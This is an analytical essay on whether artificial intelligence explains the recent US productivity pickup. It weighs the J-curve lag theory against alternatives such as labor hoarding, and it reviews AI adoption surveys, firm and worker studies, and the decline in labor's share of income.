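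In March, Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reported the first official figure for 2025, 2.2 percent. The Bureau lowered it to 2.1 percent later that month and raised it to 2.3 percent in November. Days after Brynjolfsson's article, the first official estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was also disappointing, at 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The weak quarter explains only about 0.15 points of the gap, because one quarter has little effect on the full-year average.

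Brynjolfsson may instead have been comparing the final quarters of 2024 and 2025. On that basis, the March edition of *Productivity and Costs* put growth at 2.8 percent, very close to his estimate, but the figure has since been revised down to 2.4 percent. By either measure, growth in 2025 was about two thirds higher than his 1.4 percent, so he was right that growth had risen but overstated how much.

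The more serious problem is that productivity growth slowed in 2025. It should have risen if earlier investment had started to produce gains that year, but labor productivity growth fell by almost a percentage point from 2024 and TFP growth by 0.7 points. Brynjolfsson did say that several more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm a trend. He had announced an upturn too early before, in 2021, when he and the economist Georgios Petropoulos took a 5.4 percent jump in one quarter's productivity as a sign of a surge that would match or surpass that of the 1990s. The jump was part of a pandemic spike that soon reversed.

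### Does the pickup follow AI use?

Generative AI arrived too late to have started the pickup in productivity growth. Syverson dates the start of the faster growth to mid-2022 in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, written in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. He acknowledges that AI may have begun to contribute since then.

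Rock has an answer to the timing problem. He told McAfee that the AI in today's productivity figures is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too young to show up. This fits the long lags in the 2019 chapter. It also avoids an awkward feature of the harvest claim, which is that a boom in new AI investment should be depressing measured growth. (Rock, McAfee and Brynjolfsson are co-founders of Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question.)

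Rock's explanation is hard to test because official statistics don't separate machine learning from other software, but the figures for software as a whole give it little support. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates, software capital grew 10.6 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, up from 7.3 percent in 2007–2019. If hidden investment rises in proportion to software investment, as assumed in the J-curve article, firms were building hidden assets faster than before, which is inconsistent with a harvest phase.

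The Economist made a rough estimate of how much generative AI could have added to US productivity growth. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the share of US working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 5.7 percent. If it made those hours 15 to 30 percent more productive, the 1.6-point increase would add about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. That is a large part of the 0.7-point pickup, but the estimate assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. Businesses have adopted AI faster since then, and the systems have become much more capable, yet productivity grew no faster over the year to the third quarter of 2026 than in 2025.

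Comparing industries is a better way to look for AI's influence. Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked. He then compared how much that contribution changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the employment-weighted share of firms in the sector that reported using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Sectors with more AI use tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

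Retail is the main reason the correlation between AI use and productivity acceleration is weak, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers reported using AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and chance becomes a less likely explanation. Syverson calls leaving it out treading on "thin statistical ice," and he is right to be wary. Retail also produced much of the productivity revival of the 1990s, when computers transformed logistics and inventory management. If retail is again among the leading industries with little help from AI, that is evidence against AI as the main cause of the acceleration, and there is no good reason to exclude retail.

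*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026), by Çakır Melek and Miller of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports a clearer link between AI use and productivity. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, annual productivity growth was about 2 percentage points higher in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. However, Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that sectors with high AI use were already growing faster before the pandemic, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026). A fair test therefore has to compare industries' contributions to productivity growth with their earlier contributions. When Çakır Melek and Miller made this comparison with the 2010s, AI use explained less than 3 percent of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than that of the information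 sector, which uses far more AI.

They also found that the gains were narrow. The lowest-contributing industries, making up about 64 percent of the economy, together added nothing to productivity growth. Early gains from a new technology might well be this narrow, but the industries that contributed most were often not the ones using the most AI.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reached a similar result in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He tested six measures of industries' exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024. These comparisons would miss gains confined to a few firms in each industry, and Luck's data end before AI agents were in wide use. But they make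 it unlikely that AI produced most of the early pickup.

### Other explanations

Luck attributes the rise in productivity to labor hoarding. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let their workforces shrink, so output per hour has risen without new technology. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers slowed their hours growth the most after 2022, and this held when he included the AI measures in the same regression. He also notes that output grew about 5 percent a year in the boom of 1995–2000 but has grown only 2.7 percent a year since 2019, with hours almost flat.

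Labor hoarding may explain why growth was so fast in 2024, but it can't easily explain the average since 2019. Productivity falls when firms keep surplus workers and recovers when those workers leave, so the two effects should roughly cancel out if growth is measured from the end of 2019, before the hoarding started. Growth over the whole period is still 0.7 percentage points higher than in the previous cycle.

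Tedeschi emphasizes heavier use of equipment that firms already had, such as longer factory runs, fuller hotels and busier server clusters. The strongest evidence for this comes from a version of TFP, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that removes the effect of working staff and equipment harder. CSIS reports that this measure grew only 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent. If the adjustment is right, there has been almost no recent improvement in technology or efficiency for AI to explain. The adjustment is an estimate, though, because statisticians can't directly observe how hard firms use their machines. Some of the busier servers are also running AI, and Axios quotes Tedeschi as saying that AI is "part of the story."

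Spending on data centers may explain less of the recent growth in productivity than its size suggests. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that such spending and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But building data centers adds to hours worked as well as output, so it doesn't necessarily raise output per hour. The equipment can raise it later, once firms are using it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that computers and other information processing equipment added only 0.1 percentage points to labor productivity growth in 2024, the best recent year, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s.

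Changes in the workforce may have inflated the latest figures. The Economist points out that tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment removed many workers from low-productivity jobs, which raises the average. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* adds that official data may miss unauthorized immigrants who are still working. In that case, statisticians would be dividing output by too few hours and overstating productivity. Neither effect can explain the start of the pickup in 2022, when hiring was still strong.

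The surge in new businesses and job changes during the recovery from the pandemic fits the timing better. People may have moved to jobs where they produced more, and new firms may have replaced less efficient ones. Syverson mentions this possibility but doesn't estimate its size, so the evidence for it so far is little more than the matching dates.

Most of these explanations imply that growth will fade, because firms run out of surplus workers to shed and hotels run out of empty rooms. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the chance that the improvement will last, using a model in which the economy switches between long spells of high and low productivity growth. With data through 2025, the probability of a high-growth spell was 57 percent based on labor productivity, but only 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. The results were similarly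 mixed when the model used data only up to 1997, although a boom was already under way. The San Francisco Fed economists see this as grounds for "cautious optimism," but it is weak support because they chose the 1990s for comparison knowing how that decade turned out.

If the lag explanation for the weak years before 2022 is right, productivity growth should have accelerated later, but a simple return to average growth would also produce an acceleration. A sharper test is whether the industries that invested early in machine learning looked unproductive while they were investing. Tedeschi found that the sectors that now use the most AI already had faster productivity growth before the pandemic. This counts against the lag explanation but does not refute it, because those sectors may have had other reasons to grow quickly, and today's heavy users were not necessarily the early investors.

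## Rebecca Henderson's doubts and the evidence on AI adoption

Rebecca Henderson, a Harvard economist who studies why established firms struggle with new technology, wrote the published response to the 2019 chapter. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"*, Henderson (2019) agrees that organizational inertia will delay the gains from AI. She thinks Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson may underestimate the consequences, because both firms and society have to adjust.

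Her main example was accounting. The chief strategy officer of one of the world's largest accounting firms had told her that the firm planned to hire 75 percent fewer college graduates within four to five years, largely because AI could take over much of the auditing. The firm would still have to fit AI into its procedures and persuade clients to pay for the result, which are the barriers the chapter describes. If it succeeded, productivity in accounting should rise dramatically. Henderson worried about the graduates it didn't hire and the millions of drivers whom autonomous vehicles might replace. Helping them would take investment in things like education and relocation assistance, which would also take time. Without that investment, she saw a real risk of a public backlash that could greatly slow the spread of AI.

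She adds that there will be trouble if too much of the early gain goes to owners of capital. She also expects firms to invest less in AI than would be best for society while wasting money on races against each other, a point she leaves to another chapter she co-wrote. Both can happen at once because a firm has too little reason to make discoveries that rivals can copy, while several firms pursuing the same discovery may duplicate each other's spending.

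Henderson calls herself only "a little more pessimistic" than the three economists, and she disagrees with them about speed. Her argument adds another reason for delay, which makes the theory of lags even harder to refute. But it also implies that people must lose work, or fear losing it, before a backlash can slow adoption.

The accounting example is weak evidence because it is one executive's description of a plan. Henderson doesn't name the firm, so outsiders can't check whether it made the cuts. The deadline fell in 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so any cuts made by then were not caused by today's chatbots.

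### Who uses AI?

The lag theory predicts that people will start using AI quickly but firms will reorganize around it slowly. Adoption figures often don't distinguish between a worker who has tried a chatbot, a firm that uses AI somewhere and a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI.

The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of US businesses every two weeks. It originally asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services." The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions," and the share jumped to about 17 percent. A manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements could now answer yes. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) found that the new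 wording more than doubled the rate among manufacturers.

By early October 2026 the share had reached 24.6 percent, according to a table of the Bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that businesses must now say whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI," with a reminder that this was formerly called AI. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change seems to have made little difference.

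Surveys of other groups produce very different numbers. The household figure below comes from USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), and the employment-weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in a household where anyone used AI in the past two months | June 2025 | 57% | USAFacts |
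| Workers who use generative AI at work | Nov. 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | Nov. 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | Nov. 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Firms using AI in any business function | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
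| Firms using AI in any business function | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |

The gap between 18 and 78 percent is the most puzzling. Allen attributes much of it to firm size. Most US firms are tiny, while large firms employ most workers and use AI more. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, so most of the gap must have another cause. Allen suggests that Census respondents may count only substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

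Payment records are no more comparable. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that this figure covers customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, who are not a representative sample. A payment also doesn't show that anyone used the product.

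*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* comes closest to measuring reorganization, which no survey measures directly. Among firms that used AI, 57 percent applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, so about 8 percent of all US firms used it in four or more. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, not to take over any. These figures fit the lag theory's account of early adoption, but they would look the same if AI had only a few good uses.

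### Gains and losses at work

The best-known evidence of large gains comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the best agents worked slightly faster with a small drop in quality. Few jobs suit AI so well, because the work is repetitive, the company has records of past conversations, and an agent can use a suggestion without anyone else changing how they work.

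In Denmark the gains were much smaller. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used worker surveys linked to official records to compare changes in pay and hours between workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not. Workers reported saving an average of 3 percent of their time, a little over an hour a week. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and the estimates ruled out effects above 1 percent. A new version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), covers 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, with records through December 2024. By then, most employers in these occupations had promoted chatbots and many workers had new AI-related tasks, but Humlum and Vestergaard still found no effect on pay or hours.

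Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out large effects on workers' earnings and hours, but this is limited evidence about productivity. If a worker produces 3 percent more in the same hours for the same pay, productivity rises while earnings and hours stay the same. They also stay the same if the worker spends the saved time on something of little value or takes an easier day, so Humlum and Vestergaard can't tell which of these happened.

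Executives are in a better position to see output. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Those in the United States expected 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, which is roughly as much as national productivity growth has risen since 2019.

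Executives may be better at predicting whether they will use AI than what it will do for them. According to TechInformed, a July 2026 paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, compared firms' expectations with what happened. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 percent were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match later results in their industries.

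A later McKinsey survey is somewhat more encouraging. Of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries polled in May and June 2026, 37 percent credited AI with some increase in operating profit, according to Benaich. Nearly nine in ten said their organizations used AI regularly, so most users still did not report a gain. The respondents work disproportionately at large companies, and their answers are opinions about what profits would have been without AI.

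### The early dip in manufacturing

Only one of these studies follows firms long enough to look for a dip and a recovery. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), including Brynjolfsson, analyzed Census data on US manufacturers, including their use of AI such as machine vision and software that predicts equipment failures. The data on AI use come from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are relevant to the machine learning that the 2019 chapter discussed.

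In 2021, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for size, equipment, management and other technology. To better isolate AI's effect, McElheran and colleagues also compared plants whose managers did and didn't name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. They reasoned that a lack of expertise should affect whether a plant adopts AI but not how productive it otherwise is. This method gave a loss of 44 percent, but only for plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. McElheran and colleagues warn against treating that figure as typical. A separate comparison of about 55,000 firms with their own earlier performance, covering 2012 to 2017, found a loss of around 2 percent.

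Firms that were using AI by 2017 later recovered, with faster growth in sales, employment and labor productivity over the next four years. But the comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, so it leaves out any that AI helped put out of business. The faster growth may also have only made up for earlier losses, and McElheran and colleagues couldn't determine when, or whether, the average adopter gained overall.

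The losses seem to come from real disruption. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. At plants at least 25 years old, managers also abandoned useful habits, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. Abandoning these habits accounts for roughly half of those plants' TFP losses. Younger firms did better. This is good evidence for disruptive reorganization, but not for the statistical error that the J-curve model describes. It also supports Henderson's earlier argument that old ways of working put established firms at a disadvantage against newcomers. She recalls in her comment that, when she submitted a paper making this argument about 25 years earlier, the journal's editor compared it to suggesting that the moon was made of green cheese.

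### Why large gains on tasks can leave firms unchanged

Much of the difference between a 15 percent gain in customer support and no visible effect at most firms comes from the small share of working hours in which AI is used. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 employees use AI for five hours of a 40-hour week and get 15 percent more done in those hours. The firm gains the equivalent of 0.75 workers (40 × 5/40 × 0.15), or 0.75 percent of its workforce. Sales per employee change by more than that in an ordinary year, so an executive could easily report no effect. Even this gain disappears if the extra work has to wait for a colleague's approval.

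People who expect delayed gains think all three numbers will rise as more people use AI for more of their work and managers remove the bottlenecks. People who expect modest gains think the numbers will level off, because most work is unlike answering support questions. The manufacturing results support the first view. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that firms using AI more broadly perform better commercially, though this may be because successful firms have more money to experiment with.

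The Danish results are evidence for modest effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports no change in pay or hours even for early adopters, intensive users and workplaces that had invested substantially, where gains would be expected to appear first if they were only delayed. But the records cover only two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the benefits of earlier computer investments took about seven years to peak. Repeating the comparison in a few years would be a much better test.

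AI has also improved a great deal since most of these studies collected their data. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of US firms using AI rose only from about 17 to 25 percent.

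This weakens the argument that AI's effects will be modest because it can do too little to matter, and makes slow adoption a more plausible explanation for the small gains so far. Still, the best agent falls short on most projects. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, because the client has already written down what they want and the freelancer needs to know little about the company. A firm could buy such work from an AI with hardly any reorganization. If ability is no longer the main obstacle, large savings should appear in freelance work well before they appear in a hospital or a factory.

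### Henderson's worries in 2026

Few firms report that AI has changed their headcount. The Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026 about the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced their employment, 2.3 percent said it had increased it and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers had been similar two years earlier. But these figures count firms, not jobs, so a few large employers could cut many jobs without changing the percentages much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in their operations alongside it. If that pattern holds, the reorganization that raises productivity will also bring more of the displacement that Henderson feared.

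Her accounting example concerned young people whom firms would never hire, and the evidence on early-career employment is mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) summarizes a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and other co-authors. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by around 6 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, while older workers in the same occupations gained jobs. The paper's own analysis finds higher earnings in exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment. Both findings can be true, since a graduate who misses out on an accounting job and takes another one is not unemployed. Humlum and Vestergaard studied accountants among other occupations in Denmark and found no effect in early-career jobs.

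Distrust of AI is widespread, but it has not stopped adoption. Only 14 percent of people trust the information they get from AI, according to USAFacts, yet the share of firms using it rose through most of 2026. A stronger reaction may depend on job losses that have mostly not happened. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. If the executives are right, the losses will surprise many workers, and the backlash Henderson described would become more likely.

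Henderson's prediction of underinvestment looks wrong for computing, since technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The prediction may be right for retraining and reorganization, because a firm that trains its staff can lose them to a competitor.

The most striking figure supports her concern about owners of capital. Labor's share of output, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 53.0 percent in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1947. Over the preceding year, hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Pay also grew about a percentage point more slowly than productivity in 2024 and 2025.

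None of this shows that AI caused the decline. Labor's share of income has been falling since around 2000, long before chatbots, and economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. If AI were behind the latest decline, the share should have fallen most in the industries that use AI most, and a national figure can't be used to check that. The J-curve theory implies that the true share is lower than the measured one, because labor income includes the wages of staff who build assets that are missing from measured output.
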